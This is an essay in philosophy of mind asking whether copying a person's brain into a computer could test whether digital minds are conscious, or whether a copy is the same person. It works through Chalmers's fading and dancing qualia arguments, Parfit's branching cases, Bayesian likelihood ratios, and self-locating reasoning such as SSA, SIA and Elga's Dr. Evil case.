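# Can copying a mind test whether digital minds are conscious?

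## What is copied and what is being tested

Mind uploading is the proposed transfer of a person's mind from a brain to a computer. In its non-destructive form, the brain survives. In an imagined case, Dave falls asleep at a clinic, and a scanner records his neurons and the connections between them. Technicians load the record into a computer and start a program that goes through the same steps his brain would have, with a camera for eyes and a loudspeaker for a voice. The program says its name is Dave, describes the drive to the clinic and asks how the scan went. In the next room, the man with Dave's original body wakes up and remembers the same drive.

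In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher Chalmers (2014) used himself as the example, calling the original BioDave and the digital copy DigiDave. Both are successors of the man who fell asleep, since each wakes with his memories. Chalmers did not expect a precise enough scanner soon, so the case is a thought experiment.

It does suggest a real test, though. Someone could question DigiDave about his experiences, or Dave could volunteer to be scanned and see where he finds himself when he wakes. The scan raises two separate claims, that the program has experiences and that it is Dave, and we need to know which one is being tested to judge whether either method would reveal anything.

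### Computationalism and its rivals

A system is conscious, in the sense used here, if there is something it is like to be that system. Computationalism is the view that running the right computation is enough for a conscious mind, whatever the hardware. If this view is true and DigiDave runs the right computation, then DigiDave's experience of seeing the room through the camera is as real as BioDave's experience of seeing the ceiling.

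This claim is easy to confuse with a weaker one, that a computer could behave and talk as Dave does. Someone can accept the weaker claim and still deny that the computer feels anything. Philosophers use the word "zombie" for a being that behaves like a person but has no experience, and an unconscious copy would be a digital zombie. Even the weaker claim could be false. Chalmers points out that if some part of a neuron does something no algorithm can reproduce, no program will match the brain's functioning. A copying experiment assumes that the program behaves like Dave and tests whether it has any experience.

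The word "right" in "the right computation" needs some care, because it settles what the scanner has to capture. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, begin with a definition that looks only at behaviour. Take a system with a rule δ that gives its next state for each input, and a function o that gives its output in each state. Two states x and y count as the same functional state when

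o(δ\*(x, w)) = o(δ\*(y, w)) for every possible sequence of inputs w,

where δ\* means applying the rule once for each input in the sequence. The definition has the merit that nobody has to interpret the states. But it is too coarse for consciousness, as Kanai and Ma themselves argue, because it makes a gigantic lookup table, which merely lists a response to every possible history of inputs, equivalent to the system whose responses it lists. They therefore require a match on the inside as well: disturb a component of one system and the corresponding component of the other, and the later states must change in corresponding ways. Their conclusion is conditional. If consciousness depends on this internal causal organisation, then anything that has the organisation is conscious, even if its makers call it a simulation. They do not claim that any present computer has it.

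If engineers replaced half of DigiDave's program with lookup tables, a computationalist could deny that it was conscious without giving up computationalism, even if it conversed flawlessly. The experiment therefore tests computationalism only if the copy reproduces the workings of the brain.

Biological theorists hold that consciousness is essentially biological, so no program could have it. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on the causal power a system's physical parts have over one another, so a computer could reproduce all of a brain's functions and still lack the brain's experience. Neither view requires a soul, so an argument against souls is not by itself an argument for computationalism.

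The dispute is partly about whether consciousness is the kind of property that a simulation reproduces. A simulated rainstorm is not wet, but a simulated computer is a computer, and Chalmers thinks consciousness resembles the second case. He says nobody knows how neurons produce experience or how silicon could, and he sees no difference in principle between them. That only shifts the burden of proof; his main argument is based on the gradual replacement of neurons with chips.

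### Three hypotheses about the copy

DigiDave is running and talks like Dave. Three things might be true of him:

1. He is unconscious.
2. He is conscious, but he is someone else, a new person who came into existence when the program started.
3. He is conscious and continues Dave, in whatever sense Dave continues after an ordinary night's sleep.

Computationalism rules out an unconscious DigiDave, provided that the program runs the right computation. It does not say whether he is a new person or a continuation of the old one. Chalmers shows why with an imaginary twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin has the same organisation, and so, if computationalism is true, the same kind of conscious states. Yet if somebody kills the twin, Chalmers lives, and if somebody kills Chalmers, the survival of the twin is at best a consolation. The organisation of a system may fix what its experience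 is like without fixing whose experience it is. (One can even ask whether two identical brains have two experiences or share one.)

Whether DigiDave is conscious also may not settle whether computationalism is true. If DigiDave were conscious, the strict biological view would be false, but computationalism might be false too. The chips might happen to have some physical property that experience needs and that another computer running the same program would lack. An unconscious DigiDave would refute computationalism only if everybody agreed that the program had captured the right computation, and a computationalist could always argue that the scan was faulty.

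### One person with two successors

The question of whether a copy is a new person or the original person continued is much older than talk of scanning brains into computers. Its best-known modern form is in the philosopher Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A traveller enters a cubicle on Earth, where a scanner destroys his brain and body while recording the exact state of every cell. The scanner radios the record to Mars, where another machine uses new matter to build a body exactly like his, down to the shaving cut on his lip. Some people think this is a fast way to travel, while others think the traveller dies and a replica takes his place.

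The man on Mars is flesh and blood, so the doubt about whether computers can be conscious does not apply to him. Almost everyone will grant that he is conscious, but the question of who he is remains entirely open.

Parfit then describes the Branch-Line Case, in which a new scanner records the traveller without destroying him, so he is still on Earth when he steps out of the cubicle. He learns that the machine has damaged his heart and that he has a few days to live. Over an intercom, his replica on Mars promises to look after his family and finish his book. The confident traveller's view begins to look strange here, because when the man on Earth pinches himself, the man on Mars feels nothing. They seem to be two people, although the replica was made in the same way as the one many readers had just accepted as the traveller himself.

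The clinic has the same structure. Let P be Dave before the scan, B be BioDave and D be DigiDave. Suppose that both successors are Dave:

- B = P, and D = P.
- Identity is transitive: if B is the same individual as P, and P is the same individual as D, then B is the same individual as D.
- But B is lying in a bed and D is not, so B and D are not the same individual.

So at least one successor is not Dave. DigiDave is the obvious one to rule out, since BioDave has the body. But if the clinic had destroyed the body during the scan, the same program would be running with the same memories, and many people would be tempted to say that Dave had survived in it. It is odd if whether DigiDave is Dave depends on whether BioDave is still alive. Some philosophers accept this and say that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to him. Parfit's *The Unimportance of Identity*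 describes a case where even this view fails. Surgeons transplant the two halves of one brain into two bodies, and each half supports a person with the same memories and character, so neither has a better claim to be the original person.

Parfit accepts that the person before the split cannot be identical with both successors, and concludes that identity is not what matters in survival. He thinks what matters is mainly psychological continuity, in which memories, intentions and character carry over, and one person can be psychologically continuous with two successors.

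In *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, the philosopher Lewis (1983) preserves identity by counting two people from the start, who share the early part of their lives as two roads may share a stretch before a fork. No single person becomes two, so no contradiction arises.

Each reply has a drawback, and each affects what an experiment could discover. On Lewis's account, the number of people asleep in the clinic depends on whether the technicians later start the program. Any thought in that sleeping head belongs to both people, and Lewis holds that "me" in such a thought cannot refer to one person when the first thinks it and to the other when the second does. So "I shall wake up in the bed", said before the scan, is not a straightforward prediction that one of the two gets right.

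Parfit goes further. On his view, "conscious but someone else" and "conscious and Dave" describe the same outcome. Once we know the physical and psychological facts, we know everything that happened, and we can only choose how to use the word "Dave". He does not extend this to consciousness. He imagines that we know all about the behaviour and nerves of a creature very unlike us, perhaps an insect, that wriggles as if hurt. He finds it incredible that whether it is in pain or is like an insentient machine could be merely a question of words. So on his view an experiment could at most show whether DigiDave is conscious.

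Parfit does not make this true by definition, since he describes evidence that would have changed his mind. In his example, a Japanese woman remembers a life as a Bronze Age warrior and says where the warrior buried a bracelet. Archaeologists then find the bracelet in undisturbed ground, and most people turn out to have memories of past lives that are confirmed in the same way. We might then have reason to believe in a self that can pass from one body to another. We have no such evidence, and the clinic would not provide it, because a mere replica would also wake up convinced that he was the person who had lain down.

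Not everyone agrees with him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, most philosophers who have written on the subject since the early twentieth century think that a person persists through some kind of psychological continuity. They disagree about whether this continuity needs a physical basis and whether it must not branch. Either requirement would be enough to rule out DigiDave as the same person as the original.

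### Successors in quantum mechanics

Physics may offer another way for one person to have several successors. When a photon reaches a partly silvered mirror, it can pass through or bounce off. Quantum mechanics assigns each result a number called an amplitude, whose squared size is the probability that a detector will register that result. On the usual understanding, only one result occurs. On the many-worlds interpretation, which the physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, both occur, each in its own branch, and each branch contains an experimenter who remembers setting up the mirror and sees a single result. The squared amplitude is then the branch's weight. These weights need not match the number of experimenters in each branch. If a mirror lets through one photon in ten, the branches have weights of 0.1 and 0.9, though in the simplest description each contains one experimenter. Physicists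 and philosophers still argue about why a weight should guide anyone's expectations if both results occur. Quantum mechanics assigns no such weights to BioDave and DigiDave as two successors, since they live in the same world and can talk to each other through the wall.

### What would count as evidence

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Suppose Dave's sister has a credence of 0.5 that DigiDave is conscious, and suppose she has a consciousness meter, though Chalmers notes that no such meter exists. The meter lights up for 90% of conscious systems and 30% of unconscious ones. She points it at the computer and it lights up. The likelihood ratio is the probability of that result if DigiDave is conscious divided by its probability if he is not, here 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. She updates by multiplying her odds by this ratio, so odds of 1 to 1 become 3 to 1 and her credence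 rises to 0.75. If the meter had stayed dark, the ratio would have been 0.1 / 0.7, or one seventh, and her credence would have fallen to 0.125.

Now suppose that the meter lights up for 90% of unconscious systems as well as 90% of conscious ones. The ratio is then 1, so her probability stays at 0.5 whether or not the meter lights up. To judge a proposed copying test, we likewise need to know how probable its result is if the copy is conscious and how probable it is if the copy is not.

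When Dave wakes with his eyes shut, he might know every fact about the clinic and still not know whether he is the one in the bed or the one in the computer. His degree of belief in either possibility is a self-locating credence, and philosophers disagree about how evidence should change such credences.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025: 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 who claimed no specific expertise. It defined a digital mind as any computer system capable of subjective experience, and the median respondent gave a 90% probability that such minds are possible in principle. Respondents thought brain simulations were the most likely kind of system to have that capacity. Caviola and Saad warn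 that they probably recruited too many people who already found digital minds plausible or important. Their question is also slightly broader than computationalism, since a computer might be conscious because of its hardware rather than the computation it runs. Someone could use the 90% as a starting credence, at odds of 9 to 1, but it measures one group's opinion and is not evidence that a copy would be conscious.

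Opinion about identity is much more evenly divided. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey that asked 931 professional philosophers whether teletransportation with new matter is survival or death. Overall, 38% accepted or leaned towards survival and 31% towards death. The figures were 67% and 22% among those who favoured a psychological account of identity, and 12% and 70% among those who favoured a biological one.

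## What a copy's testimony can show

The most direct way to find out whether DigiDave is conscious is to ask him. Since he talks like Dave, he will say that he is. One answer from one copy is weak evidence, so suppose that a clinic copies each of 1,000 volunteers 99 times, leaves the volunteers unharmed and interviews everybody. They can all see whether they have a body or a camera and a loudspeaker, so the 1,000 originals say "I am the original", and the 99,000 copies say "I am a copy and I am conscious".

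This lopsided tally doesn't support computationalism, because the result would be the same whether the copies are unconscious, new people or continuations of the volunteers. In each case, the computers go through the same steps as the volunteers' brains would have and send the same words to the loudspeakers. All three hypotheses give the tally a probability of about 1, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them is about 1.

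Copying more people would not help, because each copy's report has a likelihood ratio of 1, and multiplying any number of those ratios still gives 1. If ten independent readings from the imaginary consciousness meter each had a ratio of 3, their combined ratio would be 3¹⁰, or about 59,000.

Nor does it matter if the copying is slightly unreliable. Suppose each copy independently has a probability q of giving the expected answer, and k of the n copies give it. The probability of any particular sequence of answers with that total is

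qᵏ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

on all three hypotheses, and it cancels when one divides. The calculation needs only that q is the same whether or not the copies have experiences.

### What if the copies do not match?

That q is the same follows from the premise that the copies match the volunteers' functional organisation. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) specifies such an organisation without mentioning experience. He lists a system's components, the states each can be in, and the rules by which those states depend on one another and on the inputs. The match has to be detailed enough to determine everything the person is disposed to say and do.

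Suppose the premise fails, and the copies chat fluently about the weather but cannot answer when asked what red looks like. They may lack experience, but there are more mundane explanations. The scanner may have missed something that matters, such as the chemistry of the synapses. Or perhaps no program can match a neuron, in which case, as Chalmers points out, the failed copies are no evidence about whether a true match would be conscious.

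The computer scientist Aaronson notes in *Can computers become conscious?* that nobody knows how much detail a copy needs to behave almost exactly like the person. If it needs the brain's full quantum state, the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics makes the copy impossible. Quantum teleportation could move the state elsewhere, but only by destroying it in the original, so BioDave and an exact DigiDave could never exist at the same time.

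None of these failures would refute computationalism, but if scans kept failing as they improved, its defenders might have to admit that it had little bearing on people.

A successful match would also be evidence, but only against some views. Anyone who thinks that experience affects neurons in ways no program can imitate should expect the copies to fail, so 99,000 fluent copies would be strong evidence against that view. They would not be evidence against the view that the brain's workings are entirely computable and that silicon feels nothing.

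### A day in the computer and back

A person who wakes in his own body with memories of running as a program might make a better witness. On Monday night, technicians scan Dave's brain and put him under deep anaesthesia. On Tuesday, a program built from the scan runs in his place, watches a film and quarrels with his sister over a video link. That night, the technicians adjust the synapses in Dave's brain to the state they would be in if he had done those things in his own body. He wakes on Wednesday, remembers the film and says that he was in the program and it felt perfectly normal.

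Nobody doubts that Dave is conscious on Wednesday, when he describes what seems to be his own past. But his only memories of Tuesday are the ones the technicians put into his synapses, which they took from the final state of the program. The program would have reached that state with or without any experience along the way. Dave would therefore have the same memories whether or not the program was conscious on Tuesday, so the ratio is again 1. After ordinary anaesthesia, people can tell they were unconscious because their brains recorded nothing, which leaves a gap in memory. Dave has no such gap because his record of Tuesday is complete.

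The vividness of Dave's memory does not show that he experienced colours on Tuesday either. Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) argue in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument* that the brain reconstructs a remembered experience, using some of the machinery that was active the first time, rather than playing back a stored copy. They were discussing a different case, but the point also applies here. When Dave recalls the film on Wednesday, living tissue produces the colours he remembers, and it would do so even if he had experienced none on Tuesday.

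This argument gives Dave no serious reason to doubt that he was conscious on Sunday, before the scan. His memory of Sunday also depends on his synapses, but he has another reason to trust it, because his brain then was the same kind of brain that is plainly conscious now. He has no such reason to trust his memory of Tuesday unless he already assumes that computers can be conscious.

### Fading qualia

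The tally and the round trip both fail because the reports would be the same without the experience. The main reply is that the reports could not so easily occur without the experience. Chalmers defends this reply with two thought experiments about "qualia", philosophers' term for the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. He uses them to argue that any system with the same fine-grained functional organisation as a conscious being has the same experiences. He accepts that an unconscious copy is conceivable but argues that it is impossible under the laws of nature.

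The fading qualia argument assumes the opposite and tries to derive something unbelievable from it:

1. Suppose that Robot, a silicon system with exactly Dave's functional organisation, has no experience.
2. Then there could be a series of beings between Dave and Robot, in which chips take over from neurons a few at a time. Each chip does the job of the neuron it replaces, so everyone in the series says what Dave would say.
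3. Dave has vivid experiences and Robot has none, so experience must either stop suddenly somewhere in the series or fade gradually.
4. It does not stop suddenly.
5. It does not fade gradually.
6. So Robot is conscious after all.

The argument for step 4 is that if consciousness stopped suddenly, a whole field of experience would depend on a single neuron. One could divide the neuron's replacement into smaller stages until a few molecules made the difference. Chalmers thinks this would be a break in the laws of nature unlike any we know of.

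Step 5 is harder to defend. Chalmers imagines Joe, who is halfway along the series and watching a basketball game. Joe exclaims over the bright red and yellow uniforms and complains about the noise and his throbbing head. If experience fades, he would be seeing a tepid pink, hearing a distant rumble and feeling a mild twinge. He would be wrong about nearly everything he feels, even though he is rational and paying attention. Some patients with brain damage insist that they can see when they are blind, but their reasoning is impaired, while Joe reasons as well as Dave.

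The philosopher John Searle suggested that someone in Joe's position might be horrified and want to shout that he was going blind, but hear his own voice calmly describing a red object. Chalmers replies that no part of Joe's brain could be having these horrified thoughts. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done in an ordinary spectator, and Searle surely does not think that the chips are having the thoughts.

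If the argument works, it lowers the probability, before any interviews, that the copies are unconscious. It does not change the likelihood ratio of the interviews. Dave's sister might raise her credence that DigiDave is conscious from 0.5 to 0.9 after thinking about Joe, but she should not raise it again when DigiDave says he is conscious.

*How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025) gives the best recent objection. Mogensen denies that Joe is clearly conscious, so he can accept that rational, conscious beings are generally right about their own experiences. Suppose Dave's experience of the game is a particular pattern of activity across his whole brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity, because there is no exact number of neurons that makes something a brain.

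Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers replace with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some stage it is indeterminate whether there is still a bronze statue on the pedestal, but there is never a bronze statue of anyone else. Likewise, it becomes indeterminate whether Joe has Dave's vivid experience, but he never has a paler one instead. So there is never a clearly conscious person who is badly wrong about what he feels.

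This needs a further assumption, because the surgeons could start with all the neurons that handle vision. We would then expect Joe to hear the crowd but see nothing, while insisting that he saw everything, and the original difficulty would return. Mogensen avoids this by assuming that the parts of an experience are conscious only as parts of the whole, so Joe's hearing cannot continue on its own when the status of the whole is unclear. He notes that Chalmers accepts a version of this holism.

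Chalmers does not accept that it can be indeterminate whether a being is conscious, and many others also find this hard to believe. But someone who thinks that consciousness is brain activity has good reason to accept it, since what counts as brain activity is obviously vague. Mogensen's objection lets a biological theorist say that Robot is unconscious without supposing that Joe is massively mistaken, though it gives no positive reason to think that Robot is unconscious.

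Someone who does not believe Robot's reports may also wonder why they should believe Joe's. Chalmers answers that Joe is conscious and all his faculties are working. According to Mogensen, the philosopher Ned Block replies that Joe's introspection is malfunctioning badly, and that calling him healthy because his functional organisation is intact begs the question.

### Dancing qualia

Even if fading qualia are impossible, a copy might be conscious and see blue where Dave sees red. It would still be right about how vivid and varied its experiences were. Chalmers has a separate argument against the idea that the colors could differ in this way.

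Suppose that such a copy is possible, and that we turn Dave into it in ten steps, replacing a tenth of his brain with silicon each time. Red and blue are too different for all ten changes to be too small to notice, so at least one step must make a noticeable difference. At that step, when Dave's brain may already be partly silicon, we install the new circuit beside the neurons it duplicates, with a switch that puts either one in control. If someone flips the switch while Dave is looking at an apple, then on our starting assumption the colour he sees changes, say from red to blue. But his functional organisation is the same either way, so he goes on as if nothing had happened. Even if the switch is flipped repeatedly, the colour changes back and forth without his noticing.

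Chalmers finds this extremely implausible and concludes that the copy must see red. The same method works against the idea that the copy is unconscious, with Dave's experience switching between vivid and tepid. Each switch has to replace a fairly small part of the brain, because someone could say that replacing half of it creates a new person, who would have no change to notice.

Chalmers says this experiment would be pointless because we know the subject would report a constant red. He still thinks the subject would come away more convinced, with evidence that is hard to seriously dispute. This seems wrong to the extent that the evidence is the report. If we would predict the same report whether or not the colours dance, its likelihood ratio is 1, so it isn't evidence either way. The case against dancing qualia is that they were implausible to begin with.

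van Heuveln and colleagues think the argument confuses a change of experience with an experience of change. To notice that the apple has turned blue, Dave has to compare it with the apple he remembers. If remembering a colour uses the same part of the brain as seeing it, then after the switch the silicon circuit produces the remembered colour as well. He sees a blue apple and remembers a blue apple, so nothing seems to have changed. They agree that it would be very implausible for someone to experience dancing colours and not report them. Their point is that nobody in the story does experience the dancing.

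I think this explains well why Dave would not notice, but Chalmers had already seen an uncomfortable consequence. The molecules in everyone's brain change constantly without affecting how the brain functions. If experience can depend on such details and change unnoticed, the colours everyone experiences might be changing all the time. Chalmers once considered dancing qualia the stronger of his two arguments against unconscious copies, but according to Mogensen he now prefers fading qualia.

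### Tests that keep one subject

A different approach is to replace part of a person's brain and let that person judge the result. In the philosopher Susan Schneider's chip test, which Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020) describe in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, doctors temporarily suppress one region of the subject's brain and let a silicon chip do its work while the subject introspects. If the relevant kind of experience is still there, the subject concludes that the chip can support consciousness. If it is gone, the test is inconclusive, because the doctors may have wired the chip badly.

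Udell and Schwitzgebel object that the chip test has an "audience problem". People who worry that a system might show every outward sign of consciousness without being conscious should also worry that a subject with a chip might sincerely judge that nothing had changed when something had. People without that worry do not need the test. The objection is strongest when the chip is a perfect functional match, because the subject would then make the same judgement whether or not their consciousness had changed. If the match is imperfect, the subject may notice a loss, but the mismatch rather than the silicon might have caused it. Udell and Schwitzgebel still think the test could be useful to theorists with suitable views, or in combination with other tests.

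The neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe has proposed replacing a whole hemisphere of the brain with an artificial one. Each hemisphere receives the opposite half of the visual field, and a bundle of fibres called the corpus callosum connects the two. When surgeons cut this bundle to treat epilepsy, a patient's speaking hemisphere often cannot report what is shown only to the other, so many researchers think each hemisphere can have its own visual experience. Watanabe would connect the artificial hemisphere to the living one through an interface that replaces the corpus callosum. If the subject then experiences both halves of the visual field as a single scene, Watanabe thinks the machine must be contributing experience, because one hemisphere could not produce the whole scene from the signals that cross over.

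This proposal has the advantage that half the subject's brain is still biological, so the subject's consciousness is not in doubt. But the living hemisphere responds to the signals it receives, so if a machine sent the same signals as the missing hemisphere, the subject would say "I see the whole scene" whether or not the machine was conscious. To rule out an unconscious machine, Watanabe needs to assume that a rational person cannot be wrong about whether half of their visual field is missing. Chalmers makes a similar assumption about Joe.

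So neither test avoids the problem of testimony for an onlooker. The subject might still have evidence that nobody else has, but only if introspection can detect a change in experience that doesn't affect how the brain functions.

### How close is the experiment?

Nobody can yet run a human brain as a program. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. In 2024, the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000. In 2025, the MICrONS project published a reconstruction of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with roughly 200,000 cells and half a billion connections, along with recordings of activity in tens of thousands of its neurons.

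Matching a brain's wiring also doesn't guarantee matching its function. One simulation built from the fly's wiring correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming, but it treated all neurons as simple units of the same kind. To answer questions as Dave would, a copy might need to capture how each of his neurons responds and how its connections change as he learns.

Both wiring projects sliced up dead tissue, so making DigiDave with a human version of their method would destroy BioDave's brain. The chip test needs a substitute for just one brain region and leaves the subject alive, so it may be possible sooner. But the chip would still have to work enough like living tissue for the rest of the brain to carry on exactly as before.

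## Finding that you are the original

Interviewing DigiDave can't show whether he is conscious, because he would say the same things either way. Dave might learn more from whether he wakes up as the original or as a copy. If the copies are conscious, it seems he could easily have woken up as one of them, but if they are not, he couldn't have. So when he wakes up and finds that he is the original, he seems to have some evidence that the copies are not conscious.

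Turchin (2025), in *The Quantum Mars Teleporter*, proposes an experiment along these lines. In his main version, a quantum event determines whether the original survives. He also describes a simpler "million copies test" that needs no quantum mechanics, in which someone makes a million exact copies of you. Turchin reasons that the probability that you find yourself to be the original is one in a million if a copy is you, and 1 if it is not. Finding that you are the original would therefore be strong evidence that a copy is not you. The test would take an enormous amount of computing power, and Turchin worries about the welfare of the copies.

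Turchin presents this as a test of personal identity. Treating it first as a test of consciousness, with fewer copies, makes it easier to see what it could show.

### One body and 99 programs

Suppose technicians scan Dave, leave his body unharmed and start 99 digital copies. Each program begins with simulated sensations of lying in bed with eyes shut, so a conscious copy could not feel any difference until it opened its eyes. Dave knows all this in advance. He gives a credence of 1/2 to C, the hypothesis that the copies are conscious, and 1/2 to U, the hypothesis that they are unconscious. If C is true, 100 conscious beings will wake up remembering his life, whereas if U is true, only one will.

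The philosopher Nick Bostrom's self-sampling assumption (SSA) is that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, the group you count yourself as belonging to. Let the class be the conscious beings who wake up in the clinic with Dave's memories. Waking up tells Dave nothing, because at least one of them was bound to wake up on either hypothesis. Then he opens his eyes and sees his body:

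- If C is true, the probability that a random member of the class has the body is 1/100.
- If U is true, the probability is 1, because the class has only one member.
- The likelihood ratio is 1/100, so odds of 1 to 1 become 1 to 100, and Dave's credence in C falls from 1/2 to 1/101.

The self-indication assumption (SIA) is that your existence favours hypotheses in proportion to how many observers in your situation they contain. It gives Dave a different morning:

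- With his eyes shut, he is in a situation that 100 beings share if C is true and that only one being is in if U is true. So waking up turns the odds from 1 to 1 into 100 to 1, and his credence in C rises to 100/101.
- Seeing his body multiplies the odds by the same 1/100 as before. They return to 1 to 1, and his credence returns to 1/2.

On a third view, Dave should ignore which successor he is and consider only what has happened in the world. He learns that some successor has woken up and, when he looks, that some successor has woken up in the original body. Both were certain from the start, so he has no reason to revise his beliefs.

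| Rule | Credence in C, eyes shut | Credence in C after seeing the body |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 1/101 |
| SIA | 100/101 | 1/2 |
| Only what happened in the world | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If Dave starts with a credence of p and there are n copies, SSA leaves him with

p / (p + (1 − p)(n + 1)).

If he starts at 0.9, the median answer in Caviola and Saad's survey, finding that he is the original would lower his probability to about 0.08 with 99 copies, and to about nine in a million with a million copies. Under the other two rules, his probability ends up at 0.9 however many copies there are.

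### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

SSA and SIA both assume that Dave should be unsure who he is until he opens his eyes. Elga argues in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* that Dave should not trust his memory on this, even though he remembers being Dave.

In a thought experiment by Elga, Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable battlestation when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which he knows never lies. The Force has put a duplicate of him in a replica of the battlestation. The duplicate has exactly the same experiences as Dr. Evil and is reading the same message. The Force will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders within ten minutes. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should be exactly as confident that he is the duplicate as that he is Dr. Evil, so he ought to surrender.

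Elga's general principle is that you should divide your credence equally among positions that feel the same from the inside and belong to the same possible world. It doesn't require you to be as confident that you are a brain in a vat as that you are an ordinary person, because those possibilities belong to different worlds. In the clinic, the principle requires Dave to give each of the 100 positions an equal share of his credence in C, but it doesn't determine how he should divide his credence between C and U. Carlsmith (2022) notes in *A Stranger Priority?* that SSA and SIA both assume Elga's principle and differ only in how they divide credence between possible worlds.

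Elga's argument for the principle uses a man called Al. Researchers duplicate Al while he sleeps, and they also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. The toss makes no difference to the duplication. When Al wakes up, there are four possibilities: heads and he is Al (HA), heads and he is the duplicate (HD), tails and he is Al (TA), or tails and he is the duplicate (TD). Elga makes three claims about what Al should believe:

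1. His credence in heads should be 10%.
2. If he learned that he was Al, it should still be 10%.
3. If he learned that either HA or TD was true, it should still be 10%.

If we use the same letters for Al's credences, the second claim is that HA/(HA + TA) = 0.1, and the third is that HA/(HA + TD) = 0.1. So TA and TD are equal, and since they add up to 0.9, each is 0.45. The second claim then gives HA = 0.05, which leaves 0.05 for HD. Al's credence that he is Al is therefore 0.05 + 0.45, or one half.

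The third claim is the controversial one. To support it, Elga imagines that the researchers wake Al if the coin lands heads and the duplicate if it lands tails, and keep the other in a coma. Either way, the person who wakes up remembers Al's life. If he trusted those memories, he would conclude that he was Al and that the coin had landed heads. But Al could have predicted the night before that whoever woke up would think this, even though heads had only a 10% chance. Elga concludes that waking up gives that person no evidence about how the coin landed.

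Thomas (*Simulation Expectation*, 2024) describes principles of this kind as relatively uncontroversial, although he notes that the philosopher Weatherson thinks credences about who one is often have no precise value. Elga himself is not entirely comfortable with the result. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same state as him and set to be tortured if it surrendered. The Defense Force could respond with thousands of brains and Dr. Evil with millions, and it seems odd that the fate of the Earth should depend on who builds more.

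### Does the test bear on identity?

In Elga's story, Dr. Evil's duplicate vividly remembers growing up as a young evil mastermind, but it was Dr. Evil who had that childhood. Dr. Evil should still be unsure which of the two he is. Likewise, if DigiDave is conscious but a different person from Dave, he still wakes up remembering Dave's life and cannot tell that he is not Dave until he looks.

So finding that he has the body is equally improbable for Dave whether the copies are new people or continuations of him. Suppose he starts with a credence of 1/3 in each of the three hypotheses about the copies and uses SSA:

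| Hypothesis about the copies | Probability of seeing the body | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Unconscious | 1 | 98% |
| Conscious, but someone else | 1/100 | 1% |
| Conscious, and continue Dave | 1/100 | 1% |

Dave may therefore learn from the test that the copies are unconscious, but it cannot help him decide between the other two possibilities. Turchin's version appears to distinguish them only because he assigns probability 1 to finding that you are the original whenever a copy is not you. That is right if the copy has no experience, but wrong if it is a different conscious person with your memories.

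Turchin's number has a natural defence. Before the scan, Dave knows that he is the original. If the copies will be other people, he can be sure as he falls asleep that he will wake up in the bed. But he cannot rely on this in the morning, because every conscious copy will remember being just as sure. If Dave and the copies all announced with their eyes shut that they were in the bed, 99 out of 100 would be wrong. Parfit would not mind losing the distinction between the two hypotheses, since he thinks they describe the same outcome in different words.

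### Is Dave a random sample?

The test is evidence about consciousness only if SSA is the right rule, so it matters whether Dave should use SSA. The rule fits a lot of ordinary reasoning. Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, imagines two variants of a gene that slightly affect how people see colour. You know that 95% of people have one of them, but not which one. If you find out which variant you have, you should be 95% confident that it is the common one, which makes sense only if you treat yourself as a typical person. But SIA gives the same answer, because the number of people is the same on either hypothesis. The two rules give different answers when the hypotheses disagree about how many observers there are, as C and U do.

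In those cases, SSA depends on the choice of reference class. Neal (2006) sets out the calculation in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. If a hypothesis implies that d observers have your evidence and that your reference class contains r observers, SSA weights the hypothesis by d/r. Adding SIA multiplies this by r, which leaves d, so the choice of class no longer matters as long as it includes everyone who might have your evidence.

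Dave's credence depends heavily on this choice. SSA lowered his credence in C to 1/101 because the class contained only the clinic's conscious successors, of whom there are 100 if C is true and one if U is true. Suppose he also includes the world's 8 billion or so other people. Now r is almost the same on both hypotheses. While his eyes are shut, 100 members of the class share his evidence if C is true, but only one has it if U is true, so his credence in C rises to about 100/101. When he sees his body, it falls back to about 1/2. With this larger class, SSA gives practically the same results as SIA, and Dave can't learn which class to use from anything that happens in the clinic. Neal objects that such a choice doesn't reflect any belief about the world, so it shouldn't affect our beliefs about the world. Reducing Suffering's *Anthropics without Reference Classes* also traces SSA's odd implications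 to the question of who is in the class.

Carlsmith lists several of these implications. One is extreme confidence about how a fair coin will land before anyone tosses it. Suppose the clinic will toss a coin tomorrow and make 99 copies only if it lands tails, and everybody agrees that the copies would be conscious. Today, Dave knows that he is the original. If the future copies belong to his reference class, he was certain to be the original if the coin lands heads and had a 1 in 100 chance if it lands tails. So he should be about 99% confident that the coin will land heads. Another implication is strong support for solipsism, the view that nobody else is conscious. Dave was certain to be Dave if he is the only conscious person in the world, but had a 1 in 8 billion chance if there are 8 billion. So the reasoning that makes him doubt that his copies are conscious should also make him doubt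 that his sister is.

Another difficulty is that SSA with the narrow class makes Dave disagree with his sister, who knows everything about the clinic that he does. His credence in C falls to 1/101, while hers stays at 1/2 because she always knew that BioDave would open his eyes and see a body. Discussing it would not reveal any fact that either of them had missed. On SIA, Dave ends up agreeing with her.

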